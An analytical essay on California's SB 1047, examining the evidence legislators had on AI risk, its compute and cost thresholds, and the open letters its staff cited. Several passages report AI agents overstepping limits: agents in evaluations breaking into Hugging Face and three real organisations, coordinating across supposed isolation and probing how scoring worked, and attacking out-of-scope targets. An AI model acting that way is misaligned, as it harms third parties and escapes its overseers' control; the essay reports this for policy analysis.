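The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a staff analysis of the 2025 bill, includes a statement from Wiener's office that a June 2025 expert report found growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Events in 2026 have strengthened the evidence on hacking and autonomous conduct much more than the evidence on biological attacks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a randomised trial of laboratory work, which RAND had left out. The researchers assigned 153 novices either the internet alone or the internet and language models for tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. About 5 per cent of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the group without them, a difference that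 chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from the models.

This is close to the comparison the March text called for, and it found no significant help for beginners on its main measure. It did not test experts or any model from 2026, and no comparable trial of newer models seems to exist. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) gives more cause for concern about skilled users. The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

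OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. Under SB 1047's March text, a developer would have struggled to certify that such a model had no hazardous capability. The enrolled text allowed a developer to take safeguards into account when assessing the remaining risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests, so the company could have argued that it met the final standard.

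Autonomous conduct now has the most direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

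Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that month. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the company's models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, by tampering with software that others would install. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 per cent.

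The Hugging Face attack would probably not have been a critical harm under SB 1047. Agents acted with limited human oversight and did something that could well be a crime if a person did it intentionally, but the definition also required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attack would more likely have counted as a reportable safety incident, which had no damage threshold. The Attorney General would still have had to show that the bill covered the models and that the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

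## Training compute as a sign of danger

SB 1047 identified covered models mainly by the computing power, or "compute", used to train them. Compute suited a bill whose duties began before training, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run in advance but can't test a model until it exists. It is harder to say whether compute is also a good sign of danger, and the analyses contain only one short argument that it is.

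### The argument for 10^26

The Senate Judiciary Committee's consultant quoted Wiener's argument that it is prudent to test a model before deployment once its training passes 10^26 operations. Wiener said that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any one task is less predictable. He said that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and that safety tests of those models had found "warning signs" but no hazardous capability. He reasoned that a model above 10^26 would be larger than any yet trained, so nobody could rule out a hazardous capability without testing for it.

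The consultant cited no source for any of these premises in the Senate analysis, but footnoted definitions of AI, open letters and a newspaper article elsewhere. In June, Sharp and Tosney supplied a source for one of them. They wrote that the most advanced models used "roughly a tenth" of the threshold and cited a blog post by Factorial Funds, an investment firm, about Meta's Llama 3 models.

The premise about performance was the best supported, though it had no citation. Research on "scaling laws" had shown for several years that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows. But a model that predicts text well can't necessarily plan a cyberattack, and Wiener's own qualification applies because each hazardous capability depends on particular tasks. The premise therefore can't show that a model ten times larger will be dangerous, or that one just below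 the threshold will be safe. It suggests that tests of smaller models are poor evidence about larger ones.

The estimate of 10^25 was reasonable in spring 2024 but was soon out of date. In July, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, more than a third of the bill's threshold. Both houses passed the bill the next month.

Wiener's argument gives a good reason to look for danger at a new scale, but a weaker reason to assume that the danger is there. Sharp and Tosney did not distinguish between them. They justified deleting the limited duty exemption by saying that the bill was "predicated on the notion that advanced AI models are inherently risky" above a certain level of compute. One page earlier, they had written that 10^26 models "may end up being completely harmless", which is closer to Wiener's argument.

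The argument also doesn't justify setting the threshold at 10^26 operations rather than, say, 5 × 10^25. Its only basis for 10^26 is that no model had yet been trained with that much compute, which describes the industry in 2024 and not a measured level of danger.

### Where the "warning signs" came from

Wiener's claim about safety tests most likely comes from the Center for AI Safety's letter, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's consultant reproduced fifteen pages later. The letter also refers to "warning signs" about the next generation of models, and METR is the only tester it quotes.

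METR's statement about autonomous replication appears to date from spring 2023, when the group was called ARC Evals and had just tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. If so, it was about a year old when senators read it, although the letter introduced it after three events from "this past week". METR was concerned about systems "more capable than Claude and GPT-4". Such systems may already have been on the market when senators read the statement, because Anthropic had released Claude 3 by then.

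The tests concerned only part of what the bill covered. Barnes, who led the testing team, says in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that the group was looking for models that might try to seize power on their own, rather than models that might tell a person something harmful. The results therefore provide evidence about how models act on their own, but little evidence about weapons, the only danger mentioned in the bill's findings.

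On an older version of its website, METR reported that even the most capable public models did not seem able to take "fairly basic steps toward autonomous replication". It added that its evaluations were not yet robust, partly because it had not fine-tuned the models to correct their weaknesses. OpenAI had given the testers early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and the testers could not fine-tune the versions they had.

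So the testers had found no danger, but they did not trust their tests enough to promise that the next models would be safe. Their doubt supports Wiener's conclusion that developers should test larger models. Calling it a warning sign is a stretch, because that would normally mean some trace of the danger itself. Wiener may have had other tests in mind, but neither analysis identifies any.

According to METR's site, tests showing that a model could not replicate autonomously could also form part of a "safety argument", a simple case that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The March text allowed something similar with its positive safety determination, but after the June amendments a developer would have had the same basic duties whether its test results were excellent or alarming.

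### Thresholds from Washington and Brussels

The Senate consultant noted that the bill used the same threshold as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but the order attached a much lighter duty to it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe the relevant section as instructing the Secretary of Commerce to require extensive reporting from developers. A government can reasonably ask for reports on weak suspicion, but it needs a stronger case to stop a company from releasing a product.

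Using the federal number spared companies already counting operations for the federal government from needing a different count for the state, but it added no evidence about danger. The bill's drafters also left out a useful part of the order, a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This was a thousand times lower than the general threshold, and biological weapons were among the few threats that the Legislature named in its findings. President Trump revoked the order, and with it the federal threshold, in January 2025, within weeks of when the state law would have taken effect if Newsom had signed it.

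The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Sharp and Tosney called this threshold "comparable" to California's, but it is ten times lower. By their estimate, the best models at the time had already used roughly 10^25 operations in training, well below California's threshold.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that a training run at the threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $10.4 million, and one at 10^26 about $104 million. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. He therefore expected the European threshold of 10^25 to affect more companies than regulators had anticipated.

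### The $100 million test

Wiener told the Senate committee that his bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In March that figure only described market costs, but the June amendments made it a legal condition for the bill to apply. The test used cloud prices on the date training began, so it excluded salaries and data, and a company that owned its chips would still have used the cloud price.

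MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains the change as a response to critics. Some feared that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations. They also worried that a clause covering any model with "similar or greater performance" might eventually catch small developers. Wiener added the cost test and removed the performance clause. Supporters of regulation argued at the time, to MultiState's analysts or at least publicly, that this would shorten the bill's useful life.

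At Clark's prices, the cost test changed almost nothing in 2024, because 10^26 operations already cost slightly more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would probably have replaced the number of operations as the test that decided which models the law covered. If the price halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $52 million, and a developer would need about 1.9 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million (calculated from Clark's estimate). The bill also raised the dollar threshold with inflation from 2026.

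The cost threshold protected small companies well, but it was a poor measure of danger because a model does not become safer when the chips used to train it get cheaper.

### The fine-tuning calculation

The bill also needed a rule for models modified by someone other than the original developer. Under the early June version, a company that fine-tuned a model became responsible for it if the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original training compute. The Assembly committee's amendments replaced that share with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds were close for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the fixed threshold was about an eighth of the old one, so responsibility would have passed after much less fine-tuning.

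Sharp and Tosney then questioned this threshold. It would keep the original developer responsible for a model's safety until the model had received nearly a third as much training again, and they doubted that a developer could meet that responsibility. They cited leaked specifications that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens. The consultants saw a "clear disconnect" between these numbers.

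The comparison was in tokens, but the bill set its threshold in operations. If GPT-4 used about 10^25 operations on 13 trillion tokens, the figures given with the comparison, each token took about 7.7 × 10^11 operations. The table applies that rate to the other quantities.

| | Tokens | Operations (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's original training | 13 trillion | About 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples | 204,800 | About 1.6 × 10^17 |
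| The bill's fine-tuning threshold | About 39 trillion | 3 × 10^25 |

The threshold is about 190 million times the compute needed for 100 examples, a gap of about eight orders of magnitude. This estimate is rough because developers often run through the examples several times, and a model large enough for the bill to cover would probably need more operations per token than GPT-4. If it needed ten times as many, the gap would still be about seven orders of magnitude.

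The sources for both figures were weak. The 13 trillion figure came from a Twitter post by Yam Peleg in July 2023, and the consultants warned that it might not be entirely reliable. Their footnote for OpenAI's figure gives the title of a GPT-4o announcement but the web address of the company's fine-tuning guide. These problems matter less because the gap would remain enormous even if both figures were wrong by a factor of ten.

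The inference is much less secure than the arithmetic, because a model's behaviour can change without the model gaining a dangerous new capability. OpenAI's guide is for customers who want to adapt a model to their own purposes, such as answering in a certain tone or format. A hundred examples can teach a chatbot to write like a lawyer, but they are unlikely to teach it virology it hasn't already learned.

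Light fine-tuning can still be dangerous if the model already has a dangerous capability. If a model can write destructive malware but its developer has trained it to refuse, fine-tuning on a few examples might undo the refusal. The bill covered this case by defining "post-training modification" to include removing safeguards and requiring the original developer to assess the risk. The consultants' numbers support that requirement, but they do not show that cheap fine-tuning makes a harmless model dangerous.

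They also do not show that 3 × 10^25 operations was the wrong threshold for transferring responsibility. With a threshold near 10^17, every small business that adapted a covered model to answer customers' emails would have counted as a developer. The threshold is better compared with the compute that fine-tuning usually takes, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts at less than 1 per cent of the compute for the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24, or a thirtieth of the threshold. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible in almost every case.

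The final text kept the threshold and added a minimum cost of $10 million. At Clark's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $31 million, so the new condition would have had no effect until prices fell by about two thirds.

The drafters also added the $10 million figure to the definition of a "covered model derivative", the term for modified copies that remained the original developer's responsibility. The definition covers a copy fine-tuned with compute "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out cheaply fine-tuned copies, which were the ones that had worried the consultants. But the wording is ambiguous, and a court might have avoided that result by treating the cost as part of the limit that the fine-tuning must not exceed.

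### Would the threshold go out of date?

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such thresholds would be "obsolete within a year". If computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations and the law will cover too much. The law will also miss dangerous models if more efficient training allows them to be built with less than 10^26. The $100 million test addresses the first problem by excluding models that cost less to train, but this makes the second problem worse.

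The Senate consultant's answer relied on the performance clause, which covered a smaller model if it matched one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the consultant also found the clause unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The version quoted in the analysis compared models with one trained "in 2024", which fixed the standard at that year's technology. Wiener had already agreed to delete those words. Without them, the standard might have risen as training methods improved, and a small model that matched the best of 2024 might not have been covered.

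To account for rising efficiency, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) favored a different measure, "effective compute", which it called highly promising. This measure adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods, so a run that gets twice as much from each operation counts as twice as large. The bill's performance clause was a crude attempt at the same adjustment. After Wiener removed it, the bill had no automatic way to respond to more efficient training.

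### Can small models be riskier?

The Chamber's coalition also argued that smaller or less capable models "can present much greater risks" than large ones. The Senate consultant quoted this objection but did not answer it. The coalition was right in principle, since a model built for biological research could be more useful to a weapon maker than a much larger chatbot. This is presumably why the executive order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

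The coalition gave no example, and its point was awkward for the bill's opponents because the obvious remedy for dangerous small models is to regulate them too. The trade associations in the coalition were not asking for that. The danger of some small models also doesn't show that the largest ones are safe.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made a more careful case against fixed compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection applies to any fixed number, whether 10^25 or 10^27.

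Developers can make models more capable in several ways without passing a training threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, at much lower cost. SB 1047 would probably not have covered such a model, because its definition of a derivative included only copies of a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos also list expanding an existing model, reusing one to speed up the training of another, and using more compute for inference, when a trained model produces its answers.

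Heim and Koessler accepted that compute was an imperfect measure but defended it as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve closer examination. They called the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", since regulators can use both, selecting models by compute and then testing them to decide what to do.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal article, also records support for such thresholds from scholars, AI laboratories and governments. The defence of thresholds as a filter answers part of Hooker's criticism, because a filter can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models. But this defence works only if regulators can find the missed models another way or adjust the filter quickly.

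SB 1047 used compute partly in the way Heim and Koessler recommended. Crossing the threshold did not ban a model, and whether a developer could release it depended on an assessment of risk. But crossing it also triggered security, shutdown and auditing duties before any test had found a problem. For models below the threshold, the bill's main safeguard was whistleblower protection. The final text let employees of a covered model's developer report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even from a model that was not covered. This was useful, but it depended on someone inside the company noticing the danger and on the company also having a covered model.

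### Updating the number

Sharp and Tosney sensibly acknowledged that nobody knew how much training compute made a model dangerous, and their answer was to let a regulator raise or lower the threshold. They reasoned that better data and model design might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm. They also reasoned that models trained with 10^27 or even 10^29 operations might become common, and testing every 10^26 model would then waste the regulator's time.

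Amendments to the bill required the Frontier Model Division to issue new thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The division had to consider how much compute developers had used to train models found likely to cause a critical harm, along with federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. The final text gave this task to the Government Operations Agency and changed the target from models posing the "greatest risk" to those posing "significant risk", which would have allowed the thresholds to cover more models. If the agency had missed the deadline, the 2024 thresholds would have stayed in force.

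The mechanism had two weaknesses. For the first two years, only a new law could change the compute threshold. After that, the agency could lower the threshold to any level, but it could not change the $100 million cost minimum. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis acknowledged that the Legislature might have to act again if models trained with 10^26 operations became both dangerous and cheap.

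If a developer had found a way to train a model capable of serious cyberattacks for $40 million, the model would have cost too little to fall under the law, even if the agency had set the compute threshold at 10^25 operations. The Chamber's prediction that the Legislature would have to amend the bill again was therefore plausible for cheap models, though "within a year" was too short.

### How the forecasts held up

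xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was apparently the first publicly released model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It came out about ten months after the Senate committee's hearing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that Grok 3 and its successor Grok 4, released that July, each used several times 10^26 operations. These are outside estimates based on evidence such as the hardware used, and companies rarely publish an exact figure.

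Wiener was therefore right that the next generation of models would reach his threshold. The Chamber's forecast was mostly wrong for the period it covered. In spring 2025, startups had not begun to reach the threshold. Only a few models were known or suspected to have passed 10^26 operations, and they belonged to well-funded companies that the bill was meant to cover.

The stronger challenge to Wiener's premise came from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI starting from a smaller model and putting more effort into the later stages of training. One exception does not refute Wiener's premise, which concerned the average across models, but this one involved a leading company's main product, and ranking the two models by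 compute would have put them in the wrong order.

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-5. If the total was below 10^26 operations, SB 1047's compute threshold would have excluded GPT-5 while possibly covering the weaker GPT-4.5. The performance clause in the March text might have covered GPT-5 anyway. Under the final text, the agency could have lowered the threshold to cover it in 2027 at the earliest, and only if the training had cost more than $100 million.

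Inference has also become more important since the Legislature voted. On 12 September 2024, two weeks after the Senate's final vote, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through long chains of reasoning before it answered. A developer can improve such a model's results without more training by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. The bill's threshold excluded the compute used for inference and counted only the compute used to train a model.

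This gap would have been manageable for a covered model, since its developer would have had to assess the risk of critical harm and could have tested the model with a lot of inference. Developers of models below the threshold would have had no such duty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as a basic limit of current thresholds, because inference can change a model's risk without changing its training compute. In his veto message, two and a half weeks after o1-preview appeared, Newsom objected to using size as a test.

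## Open letters, endorsements and other sources the staff relied on

Legislators received the argument for a compute threshold with almost no citations. Staff cited sources for the broader claim that advanced AI is dangerous, but most were statements of opinion: open letters, a set of principles, and endorsements from two famous scientists. Neither policy analysis supports its claims about risk with a peer-reviewed study or a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what problems it found. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023.

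### What each kind of source can establish

Nearly all the sources in the two analyses belong to one of seven kinds, which differ in how much they can prove about danger.

Both analyses quote at length from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. An official framework like this shows that a public body takes a risk seriously and how it wants people to manage it. In the quoted passage, NIST says that AI risks can be high or low in probability and in impact, but it doesn't rate any particular risk on either measure.

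Expert statements, such as open letters, show what the signatories believe. They are also some evidence that those beliefs are true, depending on what the signatories know and whether other experts agree. A think-tank report can add an argument that readers can check. The analyses cite only one such report, from the Center for a New American Security, which argues that regulation should not wait for harm.

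Journalism is good evidence of events and of what people said about them. The Senate consultant used a *Washington Post* article to show that universities had far less computing power than companies. A company's statements show what it has promised or admitted. An admission of danger usually deserves more weight than a claim of safety, although a company may also benefit from making its product sound powerful.

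A letter from an interested party, such as a sponsor or trade association, is reliable evidence only of that party's position, so a consultant has to check its factual claims elsewhere. A figure in an informal web source, such as a blog post or tweet, may be correct, but readers have little way of knowing.

The table covers every source in the footnotes of the two analyses. A dash means the analysis does not cite the source for that purpose.

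| Source | Kind | Senate Judiciary | Assembly Privacy | What staff used it for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional Research Service report | Official | Note 2 | – | AI is hard to define |
| Draft state privacy rules, US Code, two OECD documents | Official | Notes 3–6 | – | Definitions of AI |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Official framework | Note 7 | Note 3 | Principles for protecting the public |
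| NIST framework | Official framework | Quoted without a note | Note 2 | AI risks are serious and hard to manage |
| Asilomar Principles | Expert statement | Described without a note | Note 1 | AI risks may be catastrophic |
| Pause letter | Expert statement | Note 8 | Note 5 | Experts fear loss of control |
| Extinction statement | Expert statement | Note 9 | Note 6 | Experts fear extinction |
| Center for a New American Security report | Think tank | Note 10 | Quoted without a note | Regulation should come before harm |
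| TechEquity's principles | Advocacy group | Quoted without a note | Note 4 | Developers should prove their tools safe |
| White House fact sheet | Company commitments, in an official document | Note 11 | – | Companies had promised similar safeguards |
| Sam Altman's testimony | Company statement | Note 12 | – | Testing before release is vital |
| *Washington Post* article | Journalism | Note 13 | – | Universities lack computing power |
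| Factorial Funds blog post | Informal web source | – | Note 7 | The best models used a tenth of the threshold |
| Website on the EU AI Act | Informal copy of an official text | – | Note 8 | Europe's threshold |
| Yam Peleg's tweet | Informal web source | – | Note 9 | Size of GPT-4's training data |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning guide | Company statement | – | Note 10 | A few examples can change a model's behaviour |

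The Senate analysis has 13 footnotes, but the first only records a drafting error, which leaves 12 sources. Five of these help define AI. Only the two open letters and the think-tank report directly support the claim that AI could be catastrophic. In the Assembly analysis, the first six notes belong to text reprinted from the Senate. Sharp and Tosney added the other four, which all concern computing power or fine-tuning.

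Some of the most prominent material has no footnote, including the letter that opens the Assembly analysis, the scientists' endorsements, and the sponsors' letters, one of which contained METR's statement about autonomous replication.

### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017, researchers and scholars at a meeting held by the Future of Life Institute in Asilomar, California, developed 23 principles for AI. The California Legislature endorsed them the next year in *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley. It passed the state Senate unanimously, but the institute acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles created no enforceable policy. CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lists hearings on the resolution in the same two committees that later analysed SB 1047.

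This history helped Wiener politically, because the Legislature had already accepted that AI might pose extreme risks. But it was not additional evidence of those risks, since legislators in 2018 had endorsed the view of the same researchers.

The Senate consultant's summary also changed the most important principle. In the summary, the principles aim to "recognize that its risks are potentially catastrophic or existential", with emphasis added. The original calls for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". The expected impact of a harm is normally its size multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of $500 million in damage has an expected impact of $5 million. The Legislature had therefore endorsed a standard that depends on an estimate of probability, but neither analysis contains such an estimate.

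The summary also makes smaller changes. It broadens the original's warning against strong assumptions about the *upper limits* of future AI into a warning against assumptions about AI's capabilities in general. It also leaves out the principle that systems able to improve or copy themselves must be subject to strict controls, which was more relevant to the bill than most of the principles it includes.

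The consultant counted 1,200 "leading experts in the field of AI" among the endorsers, including Stephen Hawking, a physicist. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives the figures as 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, without calling any of them "leading", a word that came from the Legislature's resolution.

### Two open letters from 2023

The Future of Life Institute also organised the "pause letter" of 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Both analyses quote two long paragraphs of the letter accurately.

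In those paragraphs, the signatories asked about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, but gave no evidence of how likely these outcomes were. Their argument about when to regulate is more useful. They quoted OpenAI's suggestion that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and argued that this point had arrived. That supports a law whose duties begin before training, although SB 1047 would have allowed the training the signatories wanted to stop.

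Both analyses name three signatories: Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and the businessmen Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. They omit Yoshua Bengio, whom VentureBeat lists as a signatory and whose scientific standing would have helped the staff's case more than Wozniak's.

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Roose reports that more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement aims to "open up discussion", according to its preamble, quoted in Fortune (2023).

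The Senate consultant quoted the sentence correctly but introduced it as a warning about "the existential risk posed by *unethical* AI development" (emphasis added). The signatories had not mentioned ethics. The word "unethical" implies that a conscientious company would not create the danger, but researchers who fear loss of control generally think well-meaning developers could cause it by accident. Sharp and Tosney reprinted the description unchanged.

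### "A Right to Warn"

The Assembly analysis opens with three paragraphs from a newer letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Sharp and Tosney wrote that current and former OpenAI employees released it on 2 June, but the letter is dated 4 June, and SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported its release that day.

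The consultants' account of the signatories was also incomplete. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous. The other two were one former and one current Google DeepMind employee, and the current one, Neel Nanda, had previously worked at Anthropic. The mistake slightly weakened the staff's case, since concern among employees of three companies is harder to dismiss as a dispute within one.

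In a third slip, Sharp and Tosney wrote that companies had "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks "with the world". The signatories had written that companies had weak obligations to share some information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

The letter's main subject was employees' freedom to speak. Its signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public when other channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help because they cover illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The letter was good support for the bill's whistleblower provisions.

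The letter was weaker support for the claim about extinction. Its signatories had worked inside the companies and may have seen evidence that outsiders had not, so their concern deserves some weight. But they disclosed no test results, and wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking freely. Legislators could reasonably conclude that the companies held important information about risk, which is a reason to require disclosure, though they could not tell from the letter whether that information was alarming.

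### "No basis in reality"

The sharpest exchange about evidence was between a technology trade association and the Senate consultant. In its opposition letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that the bill would make developers write "speculative fiction" about runaway machines and models and "other nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality."

The association did not deny that people could use AI to do harm. Earlier in the letter, it argued that the law should deal with those users and with dangerous applications rather than with model developers. The consultant took the phrase more broadly, as a claim that all "threats of critical harm from advanced AI systems" were imaginary. The words "other nightmare scenarios" could be read that way, but all of the association's examples involved machines out of control.

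The consultant replied that the claim contradicted "very clear public proclamations from industry leaders and leading academics", then quoted part of the extinction statement and endorsements of the bill by Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Hinton called the risks "very real" and the bill "very sensible". Bengio wrote that AI beyond a certain level of capability "can pose meaningful risks to democracies and public safety" and called the bill a practical approach. Neither endorsement mentioned extinction or estimated how likely any harm was.

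The analysis does not footnote the endorsements. They appear word for word in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that announced the bill in February. The two scientists were therefore endorsing the bill as introduced, while the consultant was analysing a version amended on 20 March. They may well have supported both versions, since each still backed the bill in August, but the analysis does not indicate that anyone had asked them about the amended one.

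The reply largely succeeds as an answer to "no basis in reality". The association made a sweeping claim and did not support it in the passage the consultant quoted, and it is hard to maintain that a fear has no basis when two of the field's founders share it. The reply also showed that the bill's supporters had not invented the concern, though not that the harm was likely, or even that anyone had found early signs of it.

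Opponents later made a more defensible claim. An August 2024 coalition letter, reproduced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, called the harms "theoretical". The word fairly described mass-casualty weapons made with AI, and quoting Hinton would not have refuted it. But the association's Todd O'Boyle was less restrained in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, published the same week. He said that legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *The Terminator*.

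A later incident counts against the stronger claim. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they were computer models out of control in a fairly literal sense, although the attack was far smaller than the harms the bill defined.

### What the argument from authority needs

The consultant replied with an argument from authority, which supports a claim by citing who believes it. This can be reasonable when readers can't judge the evidence themselves, and few legislators could have assessed a test of an AI model. But a legislator had to accept several further claims before the signatures became a reason to vote for the bill.

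The signatures show that prominent researchers and executives took catastrophic harm from AI seriously, although they came from fewer people than it seems. Bengio endorsed the Asilomar Principles, "A Right to Warn" and the bill, and signed both 2023 letters. Hinton signed or endorsed three of those five.

Hinton and Bengio understand how AI systems learn, so their views on how far the systems might progress deserve attention. But whether a better model would help someone spread a virus or shut down a power grid also depends on biology and engineering. Wiener's press release had quoted two people with national security experience, whom neither policy analysis mentions. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, warned about adversaries stealing a powerful system. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote of dangerous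 "near-term potential risks".

The credibility of the warnings also depends on whether the experts had something to gain. A chief executive who compares his own product to nuclear war is inviting regulation, which makes his warning more credible, but he may also be advertising the product's power or hoping for rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The academics had less at stake financially.

An open letter can't show how many other experts agree, because those who disagree don't sign. A survey is better evidence, but neither analysis used the one Wiener's office had cited in its press release. In that survey, 70 per cent of AI researchers thought the field should give safety a higher priority, and 73 per cent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The release did not identify the survey, so a consultant would have had to look it up.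 It was still more informative than another list of prominent supporters, and it concerned misuse, the danger described in the bill's findings.

Expert agreement that a danger is serious doesn't show that this bill was the right response. The extinction statement recommends no policy, and the pause letter recommends a different policy from the bill's. Altman signed the extinction statement, but his company opposed the bill in August 2024 and argued for leaving the subject to Congress (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*). Of the expert statements in the two analyses, only Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements connect the danger to SB 1047.

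The experts quoted in the analyses gave no figure for the chance of a critical harm in the next ten years, so a legislator who accepted all of this would still not have known whether it was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Even a small chance could justify precautions, since people insure their houses against fire when the risk is much lower than one in ten. But the size of the chance affects how costly those precautions should be.

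### A sponsor's statement as evidence

The extinction statement was the most important expert opinion in the Senate analysis, and the organisation that published it was affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors. All or part of the statement appears three times, in the survey of sources, the reply to Chamber of Progress, and the Center for AI Safety's own letter supporting the bill. A hurried reader could have mistaken this repetition for agreement between several sources.

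The consultant did not hide the connection. The analysis identifies the center as the publisher on page 15 and describes it as a co-sponsor on page 31, although the formal sponsor was its action fund. The center also disclosed in its letter that it had organised the statement. But the consultant never connected these facts, and the reply to Chamber of Progress uses the quotation without naming the center.

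Despite this connection, the statement carries weight because of who signed it. Most signatories did not work for the center, and they signed more than eight months before Wiener introduced the bill. Because the center chose the wording and collected the signatures, the statement is a poor guide to what researchers as a whole believed. It is still good evidence of what Hinton, Bengio and the three chief executives were willing to endorse.

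The same problem applies to the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the Asilomar Principles and the pause letter. The Senate analysis lists it as a registered supporter of the bill, and the consultant quoted its letter to the committee three times. So two organisations that wanted SB 1047 to pass had organised every collective expert statement in that analysis. This is not very surprising, since groups that worry about AI are the ones likely to collect signatures about it. A sentence noting that the organisers supported the bill would have helped members weigh the letters.

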